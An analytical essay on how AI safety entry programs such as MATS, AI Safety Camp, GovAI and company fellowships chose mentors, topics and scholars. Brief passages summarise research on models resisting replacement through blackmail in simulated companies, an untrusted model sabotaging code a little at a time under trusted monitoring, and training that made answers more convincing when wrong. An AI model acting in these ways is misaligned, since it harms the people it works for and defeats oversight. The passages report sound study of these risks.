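MATS calls mentor time its limiting constraint. Rocket and colleagues used this to defend strict admissions, arguing that it was better to risk rejecting a strong applicant than to admit a weak one who would take up a mentor's hours.

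Money limited the number of scholars in both 2023 cohorts. MATS was appealing for donations when it opened applications for the winter cohort, and it then gave most mentors fewer places than they had asked for. Fifteen people took part in Nanda's training phase without a stipend. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let MATS admit about 18 more scholars in a cohort of 63.

Funding limited the number of scholars MATS took that winter more than mentors' time did. More hours from the same mentors would have improved supervision but added few scholars, because MATS couldn't pay for them. MATS wrote that it probably hadn't reached the point where taking more scholars would leave mentors less time for each, although a few mentors got all the places they had asked for and two went over their limit.

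Mentoring still took time from other work. Of the mentors MATS surveyed, 95% said one more scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. 74% said that without MATS they would have spent some of the time on projects they were already pursuing. Scholars reported communicating with their mentor for an average of three hours a week, or about eight hours a week per mentor. The figure per mentor is lower if several scholars counted the same group meetings.

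Most mentors thought they had helped new researchers and become better mentors, but far fewer than expected said that MATS had advanced their own agenda. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks. Mentors probably benefit more when they have problems that newcomers can finish quickly. This may have helped interpretability, where small models and ready-made tools let scholars start at once.

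MATS also paid research managers to save mentors' time. From that winter, they met scholars every week and told mentors about the scholars' progress and problems. The median mentor reported gaining only four productive hours over the whole program, but valued the service at $3,000. The main benefit may have been learning about problems early.

Later cohorts had many more mentors for each scholar. The figures come from MATS's own pages and reviews.

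| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 (or 20) | 2.7 (or 3.2) |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 1.2 |

MATS gives two figures for the number of mentors in winter 2023–24, 20 and 23, and names 23. Four of the 23 came from one research group at New York University and supervised as a team. Counting the team as one mentor would give 20, but MATS doesn't explain the difference. For summer 2022, MATS announced six mentors, but its *Summer 2022* gives seven.

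According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 prospective mentors applied, about twice as many as took part. This gave the organisers a choice, though not necessarily a surplus of good mentors, since some of the others may have withdrawn or fallen short of MATS's standards. The falling ratio of scholars to mentors is harder to interpret. Newer mentors may want only one or two scholars, MATS may be spreading a limited number of places across more mentors, and in group streams several mentors share the same scholars.

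The growth also reduces any one mentor's effect on the mix of topics. When MATS had 15 mentors, a single departure could remove an agenda, but with 100, several mentors would have to move in the same direction to change the mix noticeably.

### Mentors by agenda

The next table sorts mentors by agenda, based on the research each one was publishing around that time. "Theory" includes agent foundations, learning theory, research on conflict and cooperation between AI systems, and conceptual research on how trained systems acquire goals. The column for evaluations, oversight and control also covers robustness and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. "Other" includes mentors working on the use of language models as research assistants and mentors whose topic is unclear.

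The last row counts streams instead of people and covers only the empirical track. It comes from the unsigned analysis, with Nanda's stream added because he runs his own selection. One stream appears in two columns because it works on both interpretability and oversight.

| Cohort | Counted | Interpretability | Evaluations, oversight and control | Theory | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 mentors | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
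| Winter 2022–23 | 18 mentors | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 mentors | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 mentors | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Summer 2026 | 35 empirical streams | 9 | 24 | separate track | 3 |

Someone else would classify several of these people differently. Three of the interpretability mentors in winter 2023–24 (Stephen Casper, Erik Jenner and Andy Zou) studied models' internals largely to find or fix weaknesses. Without them, the figure would be seven.

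The lists are also imperfect. MATS's announcement for winter 2022–23 named 17 mentors but not Lee Sharkey. MATS later counted him as returning from that cohort, so the table includes him. For summer 2023, MATS announced Daniel Kokotajlo, but the final list has Claudia Shi instead. The first two rows rely mainly on announcements, so they may include people who never took part.

Even so, the early change is too large to be explained by the sorting alone. The number of theory mentors fell from 12 of 18 in winter 2022–23 to 3 of 15 the following summer. Seven theory mentors left, among them Nate Soares, Andrew Critch, Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy, and no new ones joined.

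The rest of the fall came from two returning mentors who changed topic. Alex Turner moved from shard theory to studying how to steer a model by editing its internal activity. Evan Hubinger had argued on theoretical grounds that a model might learn to deceive its trainers, and around this time he moved towards building deceptive models to study.

Applications for the winter cohort closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the summer cohort was the first that MATS recruited afterwards. AI Safety Camp's projects turned towards language models at the same point. In the MATS figures, most of the change came from new mentors replacing old ones, and a smaller part came from mentors who stayed and took up new questions.

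### What the scholars presented

The mentor count doesn't show how many scholars each mentor had or what those scholars did. The best record of both is the symposium at the end of each program, where scholars give ten-minute talks on their research.

The summer 2023 shares, a third for evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth for mechanistic interpretability, are rough because not every scholar's work appeared at the symposium and a project could count under more than one heading. In winter 2023–24, 37% of the talks were on mechanistic interpretability, almost double the summer share. Interpretability of any kind accounted for 52% of the talks and filled the first of the symposium's two days, but that share isn't comparable with the summer figure for mechanistic interpretability because it includes other kinds of interpretability work.

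Interpretability also made up a larger share of talks (52%) than of mentors (30% to 43%, depending on how one counts the three doubtful cases). Much of the gap is probably due to Nanda, who was one of 23 mentors but had about one in six scholars.

Nanda also trained many people who never became his scholars. That winter he admitted 30 people to a remote training phase, and 10 went on to do research with him after a two-week sprint in pairs. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) advertised about 32 places in the training phase and about 8 in the research phase. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda reported that five people in the summer 2025 cohort who stopped after the training phase had found other MATS mentors as a result, and that he had helped eight to ten people write papers based on their sprint projects. His selection process therefore introduces three or four times as many people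 to interpretability as his list of scholars suggests.

Projects in the other groups varied. In one from the summer 2024 cohort, listed by MATS, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human ratings makes its answers more correct or only more convincing. They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After the training, the model convinced people more often, including when it was wrong, but was no better at the tasks. This is a problem for any method of oversight that relies on people's approval. Shi Feng, who had joined MATS as a mentor the previous winter, was one of the senior authors.

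A control project from the same cohort addressed the risk that an untrusted model could do damage a little at a time, so that no single action would reveal it. The researchers continually updated an estimate of the model's trustworthiness from its past behaviour, and used that estimate to decide how strictly a weaker, trusted model should check the next piece of code.

### Who left, who joined and who changed topic

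The rise of interpretability between summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 could have come from mentors in other areas leaving, interpretability mentors joining, or returning mentors taking up interpretability.

MATS counted 7 of the 23 winter mentors as having mentored before. One of them, Kosoy, had not mentored in the summer, so only six of that summer's 15 mentors stayed on, while nine left and 17 joined.

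| Agenda | Summer 2023 | Left | Joined | Changed topic | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Evaluations, oversight and control | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Theory | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 23 |

None of the six who stayed changed groups, so the mix changed entirely because MATS had different people, at least at this level of detail.

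Interpretability's share of mentors seems to have risen more because of departures than arrivals. It started at 3 of 15 mentors, or 20%. Nine mentors left, none of whom worked on interpretability, which raised the share to 3 of 6, or 50%. Adding the 17 new mentors, 7 of whom worked on interpretability, lowers it to 10 of 23, or 43%. Counting the arrivals first instead gives 10 of 32, or 31%, and then 43% after the departures. Averaged over the two orders, departures account for about 21 of the 23 points. If the three doubtful mentors count under another agenda, the share rose by only 10 points, and the same averaging shows departures raising it by about 19 points and arrivals lowering it by about 9.

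This is a count of mentors, not scholars, and 15 is a small number to start from. MATS recruited seven interpretability mentors and ten others, and it had lost people such as Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Victoria Krakovna, who tested or supervised language models. Someone who looked only at the talks would probably conclude that MATS had recruited mainly interpretability mentors.

### The mix MATS announced and the mix it got

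The winter announcement named 17 mentors, including Evans, Perez, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading figure in AI control, but none of these three is on the final list. MATS added nine people who weren't in the announcement, four of them in interpretability.

By the same sorting as before, 6 of the 17 announced mentors (35%) worked on interpretability and 9 (53%) on evaluations, oversight and control. In the final cohort the figures were 43% and 35%. Within a few months, changes in who took part had made interpretability the largest group. This is about the clearest case in the records of a program's content following its mentors. MATS hadn't set out to favour interpretability, and it planned to correct the result afterwards.

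MATS doesn't explain why the three dropped out, but competition is one possibility. Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, ran two programs of its own that winter, the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers. A mentor with time for only one program could have chosen one of these nearby alternatives. Some MATS mentors said they would have mentored elsewhere if they hadn't been at MATS, and at least one scholar would otherwise have gone to Astra. Constellation also settled on the same $30 hourly rate after MATS did.

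One of MATS's criteria for choosing mentors is what they would do without MATS. It reasons that someone who already has a good supply of students or recruits gains little from its support, so this seems to count against a mentor. Applied strictly, the criterion would lead MATS to choose more independent researchers and people working on new research agendas. But MATS still uses many mentors from large AI companies, which can hire as they please, so the other criteria must often outweigh this one.

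Programs also share mentors. Kosoy mentored at MATS in two winters and later at PIBBSS. Abram Demski worked with newcomers at AI Safety Camp and the Moonshot Alignment Program in 2025, then had an agent foundations stream at MATS in summer 2026. When two programs teach the same small agenda, it may be because they recruited the same mentor.

Some MATS mentors are also former scholars. Jessica Rumbelow was a scholar in summer 2022 and joined as an interpretability mentor in winter 2023–24. MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as both a former scholar and a mentor. The more often this happens, the more one cohort's topics depend on those of earlier cohorts, and the harder it becomes to treat the supply of mentors as outside the program's control.

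### Cutting back interpretability

After the winter cohort, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability made up too large a share of the program. For summer 2024, it planned to choose mentors and allot places to reduce that share and make more room for evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It also planned to support more governance work and set up an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

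MATS acknowledged that interpretability was popular with both applicants and prospective mentors, but objected to the balance of topics. A program that sees its mentors as a portfolio of bets has a reason to limit any one bet, however good, and a program that worries about steering the field has a reason not to send it many new people with the same speciality. The decision went against what participants and mentors wanted, so it is a useful test of how much power organisers have.

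The evidence on whether it worked is incomplete but mostly positive. In summer 2024 MATS had 40 mentors, nearly twice as many as in the winter. Of the first 15 papers it lists from that cohort, five are on interpretability, three on evaluations, two on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), two on backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), and one each on oversight, control and theory. Interpretability's share, a third, is well below 52%, but MATS chose which papers to list, and projects that never became papers are missing. MATS also credits the cohort with contributing to a paper on debate that won an award at a conference in July 2024. That paper must have been submitted before the summer program began, so the lists don't always separate cohorts.

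The summer 2026 figures are more reliable. Nine of the 35 empirical streams, or 26%, worked on interpretability, compared with 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 13 on control and oversight. Interpretability had about as many streams as it had mentors in winter 2023–24, though the units differ, and its share fell because the other agendas grew. The count gives the megastream, which has dozens of researchers, the same weight as a stream with one mentor. Giving it more weight could move the shares in either direction, because it covers control, oversight, model internals and security.

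Applicants' interests don't explain the change. In the unsigned analysis, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams, 699 to at least one of the 11 evaluation streams and 627 to at least one of the 13 control and oversight streams. The interpretability count excludes Nanda's applicants, who apply separately and would add to the total. The interpretability streams ranked the smallest share of their applicants, 6.8%, compared with 8.6% for evaluations and 9.4% for control and oversight. If MATS had allocated places according to applications, interpretability would probably have had more.

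MATS's mix of topics also differed from the field's. In the 2025 review of the field's papers and posts, interpretability made up 26% of the year's output, the same as its share of MATS's empirical streams. But control and scalable oversight together made up only 6% of the output, against 37% of the streams. The real gap is smaller, because the category is broader in the analysis of MATS's streams than in the review, which also counts some related work under other topics. Even with a much smaller gap, MATS was training people for control and oversight well beyond those agendas' share of published work, as it had said it would.

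MATS was not the only cause of this change. Redwood published its main control paper only in December 2023, while the winter cohort was under way, and by 2026 far more researchers worked on control and could mentor. Language models had also become much more capable, which made tests of dangerous behaviour more urgent across the field. The 2026 cohort would look much the same whether organisers had wanted a different mix in 2024 or mentors had been changing their own research. Full mentor lists for the cohorts in between would help to distinguish these explanations, because a decision by organisers should change the mix at once, while shifts in mentors' research should change it gradually.

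Some of the change in topics happened within streams that kept the same label. By 2026 Nanda was telling applicants that he wanted them to use whatever method suited the problem, including methods that don't use the model's internals, such as reading and editing its written reasoning. Arthur Conmy's stream tested whether interpretability techniques beat simpler baselines on safety problems. The table counts both streams as interpretability, but a scholar in either might spend the summer on work that looks much like evaluations or oversight. A count of topics by mentor doesn't capture this kind of change, which is probably common among mentors who stay for several years.

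The newest cohort, which began on 28 September 2026, extends MATS beyond the agendas in the table. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks, two of them new. One covers biosecurity, and the other covers founding organisations and building the field. One biosecurity stream studies protective equipment and shelters against engineered pathogens, and another models which pandemic defences would be most cost-effective if AI made biological weapons easier to develop. A third mentor offers advice on strategy and pandemic policy but says he won't debug code. MATS introduced the new tracks when it moved from two cohorts a year to three. The organisers chose biosecurity as a subject first, then recruited mentors from a different profession to teach it. That would have been difficult when they had money for 60 scholars and were turning down requests from existing mentors.

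## What employers and funders asked for

When MATS's organisers choose mentors and scholars, they also have to consider who will hire the scholars afterwards and who will fund the program. MATS interviewed employers about their needs in 2024 and again in late 2025.

### Three types of researcher

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. yams, Jones and colleagues, who wrote up the results (yams is a username), had set out to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders. They found it only partly true, and described what employers did want by sorting researchers into three types:

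- Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new agendas. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are examples.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next one. The main example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda is another.
- Amplifiers know enough to follow the research, but their strength is managing people and projects or communicating.

| Where people would work | Most wanted | Next |
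|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies wanted Iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments, and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas, so they wanted Iterators to test those ideas and had little use for a second person with new ones. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Once an organisation approached 20 staff, its founders could no longer manage everyone, and it started looking for Amplifiers. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than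 the companies or small organisations did.

Funders of independent researchers thought they had enough talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Their examples of established directions included the agendas of MATS mentors. This is a little circular, because MATS's choice of mentors had helped define what funders considered established, and MATS was now using the funders' preferences to decide what kind of scholar to admit.

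Many applicants to MATS and similar programs wanted to be Connectors, but few employers wanted Connectors without a strong record. MATS followed employers' preferences and decided to favour Iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It also chose not to select against Amplifiers, and to give Connectors time and good peers without expecting quick results.

Demand for Iterators favors some topics over others, since Iterators need something to experiment on, usually a machine-learning model. yams and colleagues saw few jobs or grants for theoretical research that doesn't build on current AI methods. But their study can't explain why MATS moved away from theory, because the number of theory mentors had already fallen sharply by summer 2023, more than six months before the interviews. Employers may have influenced MATS informally before then, but the study mostly gave MATS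 reasons to continue in a direction it had already taken.

### What had changed by late 2025

For the follow-up study, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical employers still preferred Iterators, but they had become more selective about juniors because they lacked senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and trusted references from colleagues they knew over interviews or publications.

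AI agents had made this worse for juniors by raising the standard they had to meet. Some teams at the leading companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were starting to let agents build entire features on their own. Experienced engineers could spot and fix badly designed code from the agents, but junior engineers often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite it later.

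Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They also expected to want more people who could direct AI systems and more with research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and projects of a sensible size. Most of the technical organisations interviewed thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years as AI took over the day-to-day experiments. This nearly reverses the 2024 advice. In reply to a commenter, MATS said the companies still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for a mixture of Connector and Iterator.

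If the forecast is right, a program that selects for fast coding is preparing people for jobs that may soon be scarce. Research taste is harder to select for. Some employers wanted to observe people for longer than three months, which they said was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. These trials could add to the pressure to choose topics that newcomers can finish quickly.

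### How far to trust the interviews

MATS runs a program and chose whom to interview, and some of its conclusions favor it. The late 2025 study found that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring because employers can watch participants work for months. Other findings, such as the complaint about three-month projects, are less flattering, so MATS doesn't seem to have reported only what suited it. Neither study gives the number of interviewees behind each finding, and MATS describes the second as a synthesis of impressions.

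A bigger problem is that existing organisations can only describe their own vacancies. One commenter on the 2024 study compared asking them how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Hiring plans don't include people who would have founded an organisation around a neglected agenda. In reply, yams said they had deliberately said little about founders.

Another commenter argued that each extra Iterator adds less to an agenda than the last, since earlier ones have already done the easy experiments. yams answered that interviewees often asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, and that each agenda could take on over a hundred Iterators with enough managers and money.

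A member of Anthropic's interpretability team also objected to the ranking, because the team considered managers its most important hire at the time. yams thought this was compatible with the study, since one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators. A team with one crucial vacancy cares most about filling it, but a program needs to know how many people of each type to train.

The studies are fairly good evidence of the kinds of people established technical employers wanted to hire, better evidence of what MATS believed when it chose its scholars, and weak evidence of what the field needed. Their forecasts deserve particular caution, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and MATS hasn't systematically checked that study against what happened later.

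### Coding tests

MATS began testing applicants' programming before the first study was finished. For winter 2023–24 it paid CodeSignal, a company that runs online coding tests, to screen applicants to its empirical streams. The tests covered general programming rather than machine learning. Among accepted scholars, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

The gap doesn't show how much the test mattered, because people who program well may also have had better research records. MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so the mentors first had to decide who would take one. They also turned down some people with perfect scores. Two mentors accepted a disproportionate number of the lower-scoring scholars, and one of them later wished that applicants had had more programming experience. MATS planned to use the tests more widely in the next cohort.

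Perez had suggested CodeSignal. He was also the 2024 study's main example of an Iterator and later a potential mentor in Anthropic's own fellowship, so one company researcher had some influence on both how MATS admitted people and its picture of a good recruit. yams and colleagues also suggested using speed to compare Iterators, reasoning that the faster of two people with the same CodeSignal score is the stronger. They knew of no comparable test for Connectors. Most interviewees thought identifying Connectors took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

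### Fellowships run by AI companies

AI companies have also started their own entry programs. Anthropic announced its Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025, and more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. The table gives the research areas advertised in each round.

| Deadline | Start | Research areas |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | March 2025 | Scalable oversight; adversarial robustness and control; model organisms; interpretability; AI welfare |
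| August 2025 | October 2025 | The same five |
| January 2026 | May and July 2026 | The same five, with a separate program for security |
| October 2026 | January 2027 | The same five and AI security |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave, or catch misbehaving in a controlled setting, to study how it happens. In one project, fellows put 16 models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. BlueDot's current technical course doesn't list it as a topic, so a newcomer was more likely to come across it in a company's program than in the best-known reading course.

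The areas barely changed in two years, which makes sense given how the program works. All the mentors listed for the first round were Anthropic researchers, and the sample papers for each area came largely from Anthropic's staff and their existing collaborators. Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. This is close to how MIRI ran its programs, except that Anthropic wants experiments. Applicants for the October 2025 cohort took a 90-minute coding screen and a 55-minute coding interview before a 15-minute research discussion and a five-hour research task.

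The program leads to jobs at Anthropic. For the mid-2026 round, the company reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received full-time offers, and for the latest round it reported that over 35% had joined. The first figure counts offers and the second counts people who joined, so they don't show a decline.

The latest round also goes beyond safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. The machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning tracks could involve work that makes models more capable as well as work that makes them safer, and their names alone don't show which.

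OpenAI's newer program is a pilot fellowship, announced in April 2026 and scheduled to run from that September to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents, privacy-preserving safety methods and severe misuse. Interpretability, one of Anthropic's standing areas, isn't among them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, OpenAI prefers technical, empirically grounded work, so both companies favour experiments.

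### How MATS won over its main funder

MATS's size has depended partly on how much funders like its mentors, so funders may influence its topics. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that early on he tried to work out how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, decided what to fund, and then to copy its method. He set up a committee of experts the funder consulted, or would consult, and used their advice to choose mentors. He said the funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

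Haimes thought this sounded like choosing mentors to please a funder, which Kidd denied. Kidd acknowledged that in the early days the grant managers had discussed with MATS what kinds of research they wanted to support. But he said that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting them, and that the funder trusted MATS's process. He thought other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, were choosier about topics because they were looking for gaps that Coefficient Giving had left.

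Kidd's account is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the funder's influence. If MATS and its main funder listen to the same experts, MATS will tend to choose mentors the funder approves of without being asked. Funders' preferences are then almost impossible to separate from senior researchers' views, and an agenda those experts rate poorly has trouble getting mentors or funding.

MATS keeps some discretion over which mentors it accepts. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor for the coming summer and about 30 advisers had reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% by the advisers' scores, rejected the bottom 40% and made its own decisions about the rest. It considered returning mentors' past ratings and reserved room for some long shots. About half of the accepted mentors came from this middle group.

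### AI Safety Camp's funding dispute

AI Safety Camp, by contrast, let project leads pursue almost any reasonable topic. Ellen told funders this was a strength because anyone unsure which approach to alignment would work should support a program with varied projects. In The Field Building Blog's *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, an outside field-builder described the camp as loved by almost everyone but still underfunded.

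Some of AI Safety Camp's funding trouble was unrelated to its research topics. Part of its money had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. (MATS never took FTX money.) They ran the 2024 edition as volunteers. In January 2024 the camp warned that it would not run another edition without funding. A minimal edition would cost about $58,000, compared with $313,000 for a normal one that paid stipends to leads and participants.

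Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions. For the 2023 edition he looked directly at the proposed projects and their leads, because the new format made them more important. Almost none of the projects excited him, and he thought the leads were much weaker than in past years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants. The new format let funders judge the research agendas themselves because leads proposed projects in advance, whereas funders had to rely largely on the camp's record when mentors or participants chose topics after the money arrived.

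Habryka later said his main reason for not supporting the camp was Ellen. He considered stopping AI a reasonable aim but found Ellen's arguments that nobody can control advanced AI incomprehensible. Ellen objected that critics were dismissing the arguments without explaining where they failed. Linsefors answered that the two organisers accepted projects independently and that Ellen hadn't accepted any that she herself would have rejected. A donor who had taken part in the camp and now worked at Apollo Research agreed with Habryka about the arguments but thought the camp's record mattered more.

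The organisers also reported that one evaluator handled their most recent applications to both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that he wouldn't be very interested in most of the projects or in the area devoted to restricting AI. With so few funders, one person's opinion can affect much of a program's income. But the topic could still get funding, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported two researchers Ellen worked with on the limits of controlling AI.

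The case against Open Philanthropy is weaker. Ellen gave several reasons why it hadn't funded the camp, including his public criticism of its support for AI companies. He had heard that another program had to adopt research topics the funder's staff liked, and said that he and Linsefors wouldn't do the same. His account of the other program was second-hand, and Open Philanthropy had rejected the camp's only application, a brief request to replace its FTX money. The organisers hadn't applied to its regular grant programs because they thought the camp didn't fit them. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving has written that when it isn't doing something people want, this is often because its staff haven't had time to consider it.

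Lack of money limited the camp's projects on restricting AI. With funding, the organisers had hoped to expand from four to 15, but only about five ran in 2025. The shortage also left them less time to question leads about their plans, and they admitted that they weren't selective enough. They rejected a fifth of the general proposals and a third of those on restricting AI. This may have made funding even harder to get, because a funder who judges the camp project by project is less likely to support it if the organisers can't afford to filter or improve the projects. The camp still managed to grow because it didn't have to pay for housing or offices and the leads gave their time, so no funder could change its topics simply by withholding a grant.

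### Do programs train staff for AI companies?

The camp's organisers came to consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, which fits Ellen's complaint that safety researchers make the companies' products look safe. On this view, an entry program that prepares people for the companies' safety teams helps the companies. MATS uses such jobs as one measure of success. In winter 2023–24, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year.

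A common argument is that people who want to do safety research have to go where the safety teams are, and the interviews partly support it. Small independent organisations wanted Iterators just as the companies did, so programs would probably have leaned towards experiments even if the companies hadn't hired any graduates. The late 2025 study also found that the companies mostly used their own engineers for jobs building safety measures into products. Outsiders from fellowships had a better chance of getting research jobs.

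One Anthropic project shows why this evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. A fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks by observing a handful of attacks and blocking the whole class they belong to. Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards for releasing models under its stricter safety level, ASL-3. A critic can say that the fellow helped a company release a more dangerous model, while a supporter can answer that the company would have released a similar model anyway, with weaker protection. Who is right depends mainly on whether the company would have delayed the release without the safeguard, which a study of hiring can't measure.

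The charge is more convincing about research topics. Anthropic expects its fellows to work on the company's research priorities, and for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts it asked for applicants who were interested in a full-time job there. It is unlikely to sponsor a project on stopping its own training runs, and none of its advertised research areas would have suited MIRI's mathematicians. Programs with other funding can offer both kinds of work. If companies come to pay for a growing share of the places open to newcomers, those topics will become harder to enter even if the number of people working on AI safety keeps rising.

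## How governance entered the programs

People who wanted to study AI governance have mostly had to do so in programs not run by AI companies. A small team worked on governance at AI Safety Camp in 2018, and a fellowship devoted to it opened in 2019. The usual account, in which governance came after the technical agendas, dates its arrival in entry programs as a whole about five years too late. That account fits MATS and MIRI, which taught almost nothing but technical research until they decided to change.

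### GovAI and its fellows

Research groups on AI governance started at Yale in 2016 and at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who taught international politics at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to succeed them both. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute until 2021, when it became an independent nonprofit.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for the subject, as Soares and Fallenstein had done for agent foundations three years earlier. Dafoe had a first draft by July 2017, about a year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The first part of the agenda covers what AI can do and what limits it, the second covers how companies, governments and the public compete over it, and the third covers what arrangements they would choose if they could cooperate. GovAI meant the agenda to introduce researchers to the field. In 2018, Remco Zwetsloot,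 another GovAI researcher, also wrote a syllabus on AI and international security that was partly for people new to both subjects.

The fellowship followed in 2019. GovAI received more than 250 applications and took five fellows that summer, or about 2%. Its core team had seven researchers, so it probably couldn't have supervised many more fellows. Oxford's name may have attracted some applicants, but governance still seems to have had many interested newcomers and very few places for them.

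GovAI's fellows have more say over their topics than most MATS scholars. Fellows in the *Summer Fellowship 2024* spent the first week or two exploring options, then settled on a proposal with advice from their mentors and the director, Ben Garfinkel. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* still offers independent research on a topic of the fellow's choice. A policy researcher working alone needs no shared code or computing budget, which may be why GovAI can leave the choice open. GovAI influences the topics through whom it admits and through its staff, who know some subjects better than others.

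### One project from start to finish

The second AI Safety Camp took place in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018. Its research topics included value learning, corrigibility, safe exploration and robustness, according to *What is the AI Safety Camp?*. Teams chose their own projects, and Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk chose policymaking.

In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) proposed a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study how a proposal becomes law and how it might change on the way. Earlier authors had suggested many ways for governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including a moratorium on research, a treaty, ordinary liability law and worldwide surveillance for rogue projects. Perry and Uuk pointed out that few of these authors had considered the policymaking process. Dafoe's agenda touched on it only briefly.

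Perry and Uuk based the paper's argument on a review of other people's theories and needed no experiments. They first sorted policies by how they affect AI risk. Funding safety research affects it directly, while a strong privacy law would affect it indirectly by leaving developers with less training data. Other policies change the government itself, for instance by speeding up its procedures, so that it can pass good AI policies later.

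They then used a typology by the political scientist Theodore Lowi, which sorts policies by what they do to people:

- Regulatory policies restrict or encourage behaviour, as a seat-belt law does.
- Distributive policies spend general tax money on a project that benefits one group, such as a dam.
- Redistributive policies move wealth between parts of society.
- Constituency policies change the government's own structure, for example by creating an agency.

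The type of policy affects the kind of opposition it will meet. A basic income and AI safety standards might both reduce risk, but Perry and Uuk expected a basic income to become a national controversy between those who would gain and those who would lose. They expected the fight over safety standards to involve mainly regulators, experts and businesses, because the public seldom takes much interest in regulation.

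The rest of the paper follows a policy from the recognition of a problem through drafting, adoption and implementation to evaluation. A bad situation becomes a policy problem only if the public finds it intolerable, the government can do something about it, and people accept that it should. How advocates describe the problem also matters. If disabled people's access to transport is described as a transport problem, a city might buy some special vans, but if it is described as a civil rights problem, the city may have to refit its buses and subways. Perry and Uuk suggested that AI governance researchers look for indicators that would carry political weight, such as the spread of autonomous weapons.

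Perry and Uuk submitted *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* to the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on 5 April 2019, almost six months after the camp. One reviewer thought it well structured and asked for little more than proofreading and a better abstract. The journal published it on 8 May. Neither author had a university post. Perry was an independent researcher in Berkeley, and Uuk gave his affiliation as Effective Altruism Estonia. A research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute later cited the paper.

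None of this tested whether their advice would work. A team that trains a cautious agent can watch whether it falls off a cliff, but advice about getting a policy adopted is hard to check without trying to get one adopted. Governance projects like these are fairly easy to finish on time, since an author can narrow a review to fit the weeks available, but a program will find it hard to tell good projects from ones that are only well written.

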